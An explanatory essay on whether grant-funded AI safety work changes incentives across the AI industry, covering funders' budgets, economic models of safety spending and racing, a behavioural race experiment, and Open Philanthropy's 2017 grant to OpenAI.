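# Does grant-funded AI safety work change incentives across the AI industry?

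## What safety grants are and what counts as changing incentives

AI safety grants pay for work to make artificial intelligence less dangerous, including technical research, model testing, public ratings of companies, training for new researchers, policy advice and advocacy. The money comes from a foundation, a government or a company's fund rather than from sales. Funders hope to influence two groups of companies, developers and deployers. Developers train AI models, and the few that train the most capable ones, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Deployers use a model in their own products or operations, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with one. A grant can pay for excellent research without changing any company's incentives. It is harder to determine whether grants change incentives across the industry, where many companies receive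 no grant money, than whether they produce good research.

Foundations are the most visible funders. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *Change agents*, a Forbes India profile of the couple, their grants often try to shape work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic through research, policy advocacy and lobbying. Tuna's reasoning is about incentives. She argues that hundreds of billions of dollars put firms under competitive pressure to push ahead, and that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an older account of its policy grants, also lists softer purposes, such as scholarships, career advice, and better training for governments and companies.

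Governments also pay for research, sometimes with private partners. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the online grants platform Manifund. Company funds range from $5 million at the data firm Mercor to computing time worth $250 million over five years from the chipmaker Nvidia. The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify because it is a charity whose wealth is a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion in March 2026 according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

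### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

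The table gives Manifund's estimates for the nine largest funders on its list.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
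| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | UK pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's money, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz's | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant round, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m |

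Adding four smaller funds brings the list to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are approximate. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving differs from Coefficient Giving's own because Manifund adds up two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from a June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, and the foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. Some commitments also span several years, such as Coefficient Giving's $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

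Further growth in safety funding depends partly on how well AI companies do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of money to two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since listed and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are themselves heavily exposed to AI. A funder whose wealth rises with a developer's share price gains even when the developer succeeds by moving fast. Some funders have taken precautions. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

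All of this funding is small compared with what the industry spends on building. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter earnings. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is about 0.14 percent of that, and the whole list is about 0.25 percent.

Grants could change companies' decisions despite being small relative to capital spending, which goes on data centres and chips that a company wants whether it behaves safely or not. A grant has to outweigh only the extra cost of the safer option in a particular decision, such as another month of testing or a feature left out, and that cost is much smaller. Some funded work also has large effects for its budget. For example, a few salaries pay for the drafting of a bill, which, if it passes, binds companies with budgets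 thousands of times larger. Conversely, $160 million of research can have little effect if no developer adopts the methods it produces.

A better comparison would be with developers' own safety spending, which they mostly do not disclose. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of all safety work is funded by grants, or whether a developer cut its own safety budget when a grant arrived.

### What an incentive is, and four ways to change a firm's conduct

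An incentive, in the sense that matters here, is the difference in payoff to a firm between acting more safely and acting less safely. A simple way to write it is

I = B − C + p × L

where B is what the firm gains from the safer course (customers' trust, for instance) and C is what that course costs, including sales lost to rivals while the firm is still testing. The last term is the expected loss that the safer course avoids: p is the chance of a lawsuit, a fine or a lost contract, and L is its size. If I is positive, safety pays.

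Suppose a developer must decide whether to run a full set of safety tests before a release. In this invented example, testing brings in $2 million of extra business and costs $10 million. Skipping the tests carries a 1 percent chance of a $300 million loss, which is an expected loss of $3 million. The incentive to test is 2 − 10 + 3, or minus $5 million, so a firm that cares only about money skips the tests. The table shows how four interventions change that figure for one firm and for its rivals.

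| Intervention | Firm A | Every other firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$5m | −$5m |
| A funder pays Firm A $6m on condition that it tests | +$1m | −$5m |
| Funded researchers release free tools that cut the cost of testing to $6m | −$1m | −$1m |
| A funded public rating alerts customers, and the chance of the loss rises to 3 percent | +$1m | +$1m |
| A law sets a $20m fine for skipping the tests and catches half of the offenders | +$5m | +$5m |

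These effects are different, though people often call them all "impact". Paying Firm A makes one firm behave better for as long as the payments last, and changes nothing else in the industry. The free tools make safety cheaper for everybody, which changes every firm's incentives, but in this example no firm acts on the change because the figure is still negative. The rating makes unsafe conduct costlier, even for firms that have never heard of the funder, but a developer can ignore it if its customers do not care.

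The law is a common rule, a requirement that binds every competitor at once. Besides imposing a fine, it reduces the cost of testing, an effect the table leaves out. Part of the $10 million cost is business lost to rivals who ship sooner, and that part shrinks if rivals have to test too. No grant produces a law directly. Legislators, opponents and a governor or president all affect whether a bill becomes law, so any credit given to the grant has to take their roles into account.

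A company's conduct can also change while its incentives stay the same, as when its chief executive reads a funded paper and becomes worried, or when it hires a safety researcher whose training a foundation paid for. Such changes may be valuable, but they depend on who is in charge, and competition from a less scrupulous rival can undermine them. Research that reveals an unnoticed danger is harder to classify. The danger itself stays the same, but managers act on the payoffs they perceive, so a higher estimate of p changes the incentives of every firm that believes the result.

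A change is sector-wide when it also reaches firms that took no part in the funded work. In the example, the free tools, the rating and the law all reach such firms, but only the rating and the law penalize those that ignore the work.

### Four questions, and the evidence that could answer them

The same four questions apply to every grant or programme that funders credit with changing the industry:

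1. What did the money buy?
2. What did firms then do differently?
3. Does a firm that ignores the work now pay a price it did not pay before?
4. What would have happened without the grant?

Public records usually show what a safety grant paid for, and funders' reports tend to stop there. To judge whether firms changed their behavior, a release that a developer delayed because of a new policy document counts for more than the document itself. The test of a sector-wide incentive is whether firms lose money by ignoring the grant-funded work, for example through a fine, a higher insurance premium or a lost contract.

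The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the grant. Another funder might have paid for the work. The developer might have done it itself, in which case the grant displaced private spending (economic models suggest when to expect this). Or the same thing might have happened a year later, in which case the grant brought it forward by a year. A similar problem arises with the people a grant employs. Coefficient Giving writes that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and it is looking for founders among staff at frontier AI companies. When a grant draws a safety researcher away from a developer, the gain is the difference between what that person does outside and what they would have done inside, which could be large or negative.

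The simplest way to test whether funded work influenced firms is to compare their conduct before and after it appeared. But during the same period, models also become more capable, accidents make the news, and legislatures act. Grants also respond to such changes. Coefficient Giving attributes its faster giving partly to rapid progress in capabilities and revenue growth at the frontier companies, and either could make developers more cautious on its own. Funding and caution could therefore rise together without one causing the other.

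Comparing developers that worked with a funded evaluator with those that didn't solves part of this problem. Suppose the share running a certain test rose from 40% to 80% in the first group over the course of the project, and from 20% to 40% in the second. Economists would subtract the second change from the first and credit the project with a rise of 20 percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is weak when firms choose whether to take part, since the willing ones were probably more careful to begin with. There are also too few frontier developers for reliable statistics.

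The comparison has a more awkward problem for anyone studying the whole sector. If the funded project led customers to expect testing, and the other firms began testing in response, the subtraction removes that effect. The further the project's influence spreads, the more the comparison understates it.

The remaining method is to trace a funded output through documents to a decision, such as a developer's policy that cites a funded test or a bill that repeats the wording of a funded draft. This can show in some detail how the work reached the decision. But companies also cite research to justify what they had already decided, and the documents don't show that nobody else would have supplied the same idea. Many internal decisions also leave no public record, so missing documents are weak evidence that the work had no influence. The best evidence of this kind is a draft of the policy or bill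 that was written before the advice arrived and differs on the point at issue.

Even the grant money is hard to track. In Trace, Manifund's public database of donations, AI assigns most of the cause-area labels, and the totals for funds that do not report are best guesses. Trace can itemise only 9 percent of an estimated $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Manifund's *regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, a fundraising appeal for a programme that lets chosen individuals make grants, argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value. Its example is $143,000 that helped a research group called Timaeus get started in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. Looking at successes is reasonable up to a point, because if one grant in fifty produces most of the good, the average grant reveals little about the programme's value.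 But a reader would also need to know what the other grants achieved and whether Timaeus would have found money elsewhere. The success in this example is also a larger grant from another funder, rather than a change in any developer's conduct.

### The dispute over how funders judge grants

A funder that never wrote down what it expected from a grant will struggle to check later whether it got it. The head of a Washington advocacy group made this complaint in June 2025, when his group had just stopped work for lack of money after Open Philanthropy, Longview and others turned it down. He was not a neutral party, but he published the refusals. Open Philanthropy gave no scores or benchmarks in its letter. It wrote that the group's "counterfactual impact" fell short of its standard for lobbying organisations and expressed doubts about the group's "political aptitudes", without explaining how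 it had assessed either.

Some funders do have written criteria, so the critic's charge that they have none is too strong. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance set out eligible subjects and types of project, and the foundation published considerations such as track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness. It gave these considerations no weights and judged applications "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that closed in 2026, scored each application from −5 to +5 and at one point funded those that averaged above 2.9, but they had no common list of what earned points. The critic had spent five years running public grant rounds for homelessness services, where written rubrics awarded a set number of points for each result. He wanted something similar for policy groups, with credit for meetings with legislators, press coverage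 and edits to bills.

He sent the five largest institutional funders a draft a week ahead. Several corrected facts, but he kept his main claim. The substantive replies came from individual fund managers, and some of those replies had been made years earlier. One manager worried that groups would game the metric, for example by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Another had come to think that cost-effectiveness estimates were so hard to get right that qualitative judgement was the best available method. A third doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria, but the homelessness programmes do. A manager who had tried forecasts in his own work reported that a useful set took five to ten hours to write, too long to repeat for every small grant.

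Several funders prefer a venture capital model. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it will back work with a high risk of failure if success could be very valuable. Its example is a niche policy proposal that will most likely fail but might influence national governments. A funder that scores proposals on steady output would probably reject it.

Since 2025 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has focused on making grants faster. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, and an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from first conversation to approval. The foundation thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years off and says that staff time is its main constraint. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more elaborate process, with a dozen part-time recommenders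 in three tracks. According to Manifund, the head of the company that runs the fund admitted in September 2026 that the year's process had "created confusion and uncertainty" and delayed decisions.

The critic seems right on the narrow point, since writing down an expectation costs little compared with a grant of tens of millions. But his proposed measures would show little about incentives. Meetings and press mentions record what a grantee did, and a group could score well on both without changing any developer's payoffs. Edits to bills come closer to measuring incentives. The venture capital comparison is also incomplete, because an investor eventually learns from the returns which investments succeeded, while a safety funder gets no such figure. The funder would have to say in advance which firms it expects to act differently, by when, and what they would lose by not doing so.

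## What economic models predict for grants, audits and fines

A funder can't predict which firms a grant will change without a theory of how firms decide what to spend on safety. Economists have started to develop such theories for AI, mostly game-theoretic models in which each firm makes the most profitable choice given what the others do. Some models cover everyday accidents that cost the deploying company money, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. Others cover a race to build the most capable AI, where a disaster would hurt everyone. The two kinds of model give different predictions about grants, largely because a company selling an ordinary product already has a reason to spend something on safety, while a racing developer has a reason to skimp on it.

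### How much safety a firm wants to buy

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the fullest model of everyday accidents. In the model, one provider rents out a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a customer service chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these accidents by paying for safety training data. The provider's data help every agency, while an agency's own data suit its task better but help only that agency.

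The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, adds its own safety data, and competes with the other firms for customers. In the basic version, the provider loses nothing directly when an accident happens, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

Each firm's decision comes down to two formulas:

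k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- k* is the safety work the firm pays for itself, measured in data points.
- k_m is the total safety work it wants, whoever supplies it.
- n is the provider's safety work, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well that work carries over to the firm's own task. Together, n^ρ is what the provider's work is worth to the firm.
- λ is the price of one unit of the firm's own safety work.
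- b is the accident cost that more safety work can remove. Fines and lost customers both raise it.
- A measures how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise, which is more in a large market.
- β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as safety work accumulates.

The firm decides how much safety work it wants in total, subtracts what the provider has already done, and buys the rest. That total rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of safety work. In the earlier formula for a firm's incentive, λ is part of the cost C, and b is part of the expected loss p × L.

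### Free work and cheaper work

Tsoy does not discuss grants, so this example extends the model with invented numbers. Suppose β is 1, a unit of safety work costs $1,000, and a firm's yearly accident losses are $10 million divided by the number of units. The provider's own contribution stays fixed, so it can be left out of the sums. The 100th unit then saves the firm about $1,010 and the 101st about $990, so the firm stops at 100.

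Now a funder gives the firm 30 units free. The firm still gains only $990 from a 101st unit, so it still wants 100 and cuts its own purchases to 70. Because the total is unchanged, accidents are as frequent as before. The firm is $30,000 better off, and the provider can recover part of that by negotiating a higher fee. Economists call this complete displacement (or crowding out).

| Change | Units each firm buys | Total units |
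|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| A funder supplies 30 units free | 70 | 100 |
| A funder supplies 120 units free | 0 | 120 |
| Funded tools halve the price of a unit | 141 | 141 |
| A law doubles the cost of accidents | 141 | 141 |
| A law requires at least 80 units | 100 | 100 |
| A law requires at least 120 units | 120 | 120 |

Halving the price works because each additional unit then costs the firm less. At $500 each, units 101 to 141 are worth buying. The effect is smaller when β is larger. If the total started at 100, halving the price would raise it to about 159 if β were 0.5, but only to about 119 if β were 3.

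It would be hard to tell from a firm's accounts which of the two grants it had received. The firm spends $70,000 on safety after the gift of 30 units and about $70,700 after the price cut, so its safety budget falls by nearly the same amount in both cases, although only the price cut makes anyone safer. A falling safety budget is therefore poor evidence of displacement, even if firms were willing to publish their safety budgets.

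A grant acts like free units when it gives a firm finished work that the firm would otherwise have bought, such as a test of its product or a ready-made set of harmful requests to train against. It acts like a lower λ when it makes the next piece of work cheaper, as open testing software or a better method for generating training data does. Training new safety researchers also acts like a lower λ, because a larger supply of them should hold down what firms pay. Hiring experienced researchers away from companies could raise λ. A public rating that drives customers away from careless firms affects b.

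When safety work gets cheaper for firms, the provider earns less in fees by doing it for them, so it does less. Firms that were already adding their own work make up the difference, and the total is still 141.

### Standards, audits and fines in the same model

A legal minimum for the safety of the finished product makes no difference if firms already exceed it, as the table shows. If the minimum is higher than firms' current level, they have to improve safety to meet it. Free safety work from a funder then lowers their compliance costs without making the product safer.

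Auditing the provider may not increase the total amount of safety work. Tsoy proves that a minimum standard for the provider's model never lowers the total. But firms respond to a safer model as they do to a gift, by buying less safety work themselves. If auditors make the provider contribute 30 more units, firms that were buying 100 units buy 70. The total rises only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds what the firms wanted. A subsidy to the provider can save duplicated effort, since one unit from the provider serves every firm, but it too raises the total only if firms have stopped buying their own safety work.

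The provider tends to invest less than the firms would jointly pay for. Its work benefits every firm, but each bargains alone and the provider recovers only part of the value in fees. By contrast, the firms themselves generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals.

Fines raise b and need no public money, but they reduce profits, and a strict regime may lead firms to drop the technology or the provider to leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but someone else has to pay for them. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect on safety in this model, because the provider passes the cost back through its fees. New liability can raise or lower safety. Firms invest more if safety work can prevent most of the accidents in question,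 but otherwise the liability mainly shrinks the market, which reduces the incentive to invest.

The formulas above assume perfect enforcement. In practice, the expected penalty also depends on the chance of being caught. The formulas omit grants that raise this chance by paying for testers or investigators. Such a grant raises the expected penalty for every firm under the law, and no firm can treat it as a substitute for its own safety work.

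The model's exclusion of catastrophic risk matters more for grants. It covers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Displacement is complete for these errors because firms lose customers after accidents and so already want the work. If most of the harm would fall on outsiders, b is small and firms want little of the work. A firm that wants 5 units and receives 30 free cuts its own work by 5, and the total rises from 5 to 30. Funders who worry about displacement should therefore prefer work that firms have little commercial reason to fund. Research on catastrophic risk fits that description better than toxicity filters do, although frontier developers pay for some of it themselves.

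The results also depend on the form of the equations. Tsoy's formulas are approximations that hold when accident costs are small relative to the market, so they are a poor guide to liability large enough to ruin a firm. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, found that weak safety regulation can lower safety. Tsoy does not find this and attributes the difference to the earlier model's cost function and its lack of competition and bargaining. No data from real firms has settled the disagreement.

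### Helping one developer in a race

In an appendix, Tsoy argues that adding rival providers would change the fees but not the level of safety. But no provider in that model gains by shipping first. When shipping first is an advantage, funding one developer also changes how its rivals behave.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race. The winner takes the whole reward unless there is a disaster, which harms everyone. A government or funder can make computing power cheaper for some or all developers, but the recipients decide how to use it.

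Cheaper computing power for everyone can make the race more dangerous. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Cheaper computing then makes a disaster more likely if each 1 percent gain in performance reduces the odds of avoiding one by more than 1 percent. If the reduction is 2 percent, a developer that doubles the computing power it uses for both lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29 percent.

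The effect of subsidising one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes the recipient so dominant that it can stop worrying about performance and spend freely on safety, and the chance of disaster can fall as low as the funder likes. A moderate subsidy may do harm, even when the recipient is more cautious than its rivals, meaning that it believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising a much more cautious developer is better than subsidising its rival, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious often lowers safety. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising even a much more cautious developer doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

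Jensen and colleagues explain how this can happen using a related case, in which the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. When the careful developer gets help, its rival compromises more on safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to make up for the lost safety. When the rival gets the help instead, it is under less pressure to compromise on safety, and the careful developer compromises less in response.

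These results are less firm than proofs because they are patterns that held when the three researchers solved the model by computer at many parameter values. The model's subsidy comes without conditions, so it resembles general support for a developer more than payment for a specified piece of safety work.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, looked at help that does depend on conduct. Their developers either take precautions, which costs money and time, or skip them and move faster. The more often the winner skipped precautions, the likelier it is to suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers copy whichever strategy is earning more. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster for a developer that never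 takes precautions:

- Above about 78 percent, developers end up choosing safety unprompted.
- Below about 33 percent, the group gains more by taking the risk.
- In between, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but the careless win and the others copy them.

Han and colleagues then let careful developers give up some of their own speed to slow down a careless rival or speed up a careful one. A punishment that stops the careless rival altogether can make developers act safely across the whole middle range. But punishment also slows development where the group would have gained from speed, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards avoid that problem, and in several scenarios they make development both faster and safe. The comparison favours rewards partly because a disaster in this model ruins only the developer that took the risk. If the public suffered as well, speed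 would benefit everyone across a narrower range, leaving less scope for over-regulation.

Han and colleagues model rewards that go only to those who acted safely in the previous round, while Jensen and colleagues model cheaper computing power that recipients can use however they like. The conditions attached to a developer's grant may therefore matter more than the developer's reputation for caution, provided that the funder can see whether the developer keeps to them.

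In a 2022 paper on voluntary safety commitments, the same four researchers who studied rewards and punishments modelled developers who could choose whether to sign a binding pledge. The model penalised only those who signed and then broke it. This avoided over-regulation and still produced good outcomes in short races. Many real pledges, however, carry no penalty for breaking them.

### The contest for leadership and the shared danger

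*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines what it would take to slow the race itself. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three frontier developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

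Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up, but developers have two reasons to go faster. Arriving earlier makes a developer more likely to win the commercial prize. And although a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three, each counts only its own third of the expected loss that its speed creates.

Gan measures the combined pressure by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule the answer is r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. The rule slows everyone equally, so delay costs nobody the prize. For a developer in the race the answer is

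N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, κ at 7.5 percent a month and π at one half, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A racing developer therefore demands 33 times as much from a month of delay as a common rule would. The table shows what follows for the probability of catastrophe during the takeoff period.

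| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75.0% |
| One developer slows to the common-rule pace | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Race, with 25% of computing power reserved for safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Race, with safety research twice as productive | 95% | 44.0% |
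| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with 25% reserved for safety | not reported | 4.1% |

Restraint by one developer has 27 percent of the effect it would have if it applied to all three. The other two slow down somewhat in this example, but if the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up.

Forcing every developer to spend more on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe, but developers respond by racing harder. At a 25 percent safety share, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the probability falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it is 4.1 percent. Nearly all of that difference comes from the slower pace under the common rule, which lowers the probability to 5.8 percent even with the original 5 percent safety share.

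On this basis Gan predicts that the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily promised internal controls and outside audits, will not slow the race. Each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could lower the danger by making companies put more effort into safety, within the limits that the table suggests. Making the same promises legally binding would not restrict speed either.

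Gan's figures for more productive safety research are the most relevant to grants, because research funders hope to buy better methods. In the model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because developers speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. This displacement is milder than in Tsoy's model, where it is complete.

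The table also supports research grants more than the general argument for common rules would suggest, though Gan does not draw the comparison. Doubling the productivity of safety research gives a slightly lower probability of catastrophe than a common rule limited to a year's delay. The much lower probabilities in the table require a takeoff period of 69 months instead of 18, which is a lot to ask of a legislature. But nobody knows what it would cost to double the productivity of safety research, or whether money could do it in time.

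None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and calculated how strong the contest for leadership must be to make that worthwhile. The model therefore can't show that the contest is that strong. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains less than half of the gap on average, and the developers' failure to count the danger to others explains the rest. If the starting probability is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest fits the assumed pace.

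Like Tsoy, Gan assumes that everyone obeys the rule. A developer that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning, so a real rule would need inspectors, and a funder might help train or pay them. The model also leaves out foreign developers and income from customers, and it doesn't let developers change pace as they see who is ahead.

### People playing a simplified race

The models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a game much like the one Han and colleagues had analysed. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved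 it one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner received a bonus worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players were about as careful with a 90 percent maximum as with a 60 percent maximum, though the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would be more careful with 90 percent. Players chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time with the 90 percent maximum and 55.8 percent with the 60 percent maximum. The effect size (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread among players) was −0.03, which is practically zero. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices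 either.

The researchers later added the group with a 10 percent maximum, whose players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The effect sizes against the other two groups were small to moderate, at 0.34 and 0.32. But 69 percent of the players in the added group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, other characteristics and paired players' influence on each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is weak evidence that larger penalties make people more careful, and no evidence that raising an already severe penalty helps.

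The opponent's behaviour mattered more. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so. In the planned analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high when the player had just chosen Safe in a level race, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The finding in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, so players who were behind took more risks. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

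The experiment was itself partly grant-funded safety work, since Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The results offer some support for the idea that developers copy each other's carelessness. If they do, a rule for all developers would be more useful than help for one. But every player faced a rival under the same rules, so the results can't show that competition caused the risk-taking. A person playing for £2 is also very different from a company with a board and lawyers. The experiment didn't test rewards for choosing Safe, audits or agreements between opponents to slow down.

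## Money paid to developers: the 2017 OpenAI grant and the 2026 inspection prize

In the economic models, help that a developer can spend as it likes has different effects from a reward for a particular act. Funders have tried both with frontier developers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered up to $20 million for starting safety inspections between rival developers.

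### What Open Philanthropy bought

Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, meaning OpenAI could spend it on anything. OpenAI was then a young nonprofit, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined the board and agreed to oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director.

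The argument in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) depends more on that role than on the money. The foundation wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale), led the field in research and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on risk.

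Most of this plan was to persuade one developer's leaders, which does not change any firm's payoffs. One expected benefit could have reached beyond that developer, because Open Philanthropy thought a leading laboratory's interest would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who did it elsewhere.

OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, but the foundation proposed general support and a partnership instead. A grant restricted to safety research would have been easier to check, although it might have displaced OpenAI's own safety spending.

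Open Philanthropy disclosed close ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views, though it also consulted other organisations before deciding on the grant.

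The foundation also planned to review the grant informally each year and in more depth after three years. Its first question was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but it did not say how large a difference would count as success.

### OpenAI after the grant

In March 2019, with a year of the grant still to run, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, saying it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board kept control, and OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, 33 times the size of the grant. When OpenAI announced the for-profit arm, it listed Karnofsky among its directors but did not disclose what he had argued for or attribute the change to Open Philanthropy's money.

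Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The same year, Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, and her brother started Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. The relationships that Open Philanthropy had disclosed now tied one of its leaders to a competitor of OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, also joined OpenAI's board in 2021. The foundation's 2017 account of the grant mentions no right to name Karnofsky's successor, so her appointment is a personal link to the funder, not a documented result of the grant.

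In November 2023 four directors, including Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors, including Toner, left the board. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the episode, and in its summary of the findings it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The only visible connection with the grant is Toner's earlier job. The episode shows how little a board seat could achieve by then. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not sustain the decision once Microsoft had offered to hire the staff and the staff were ready to accept.

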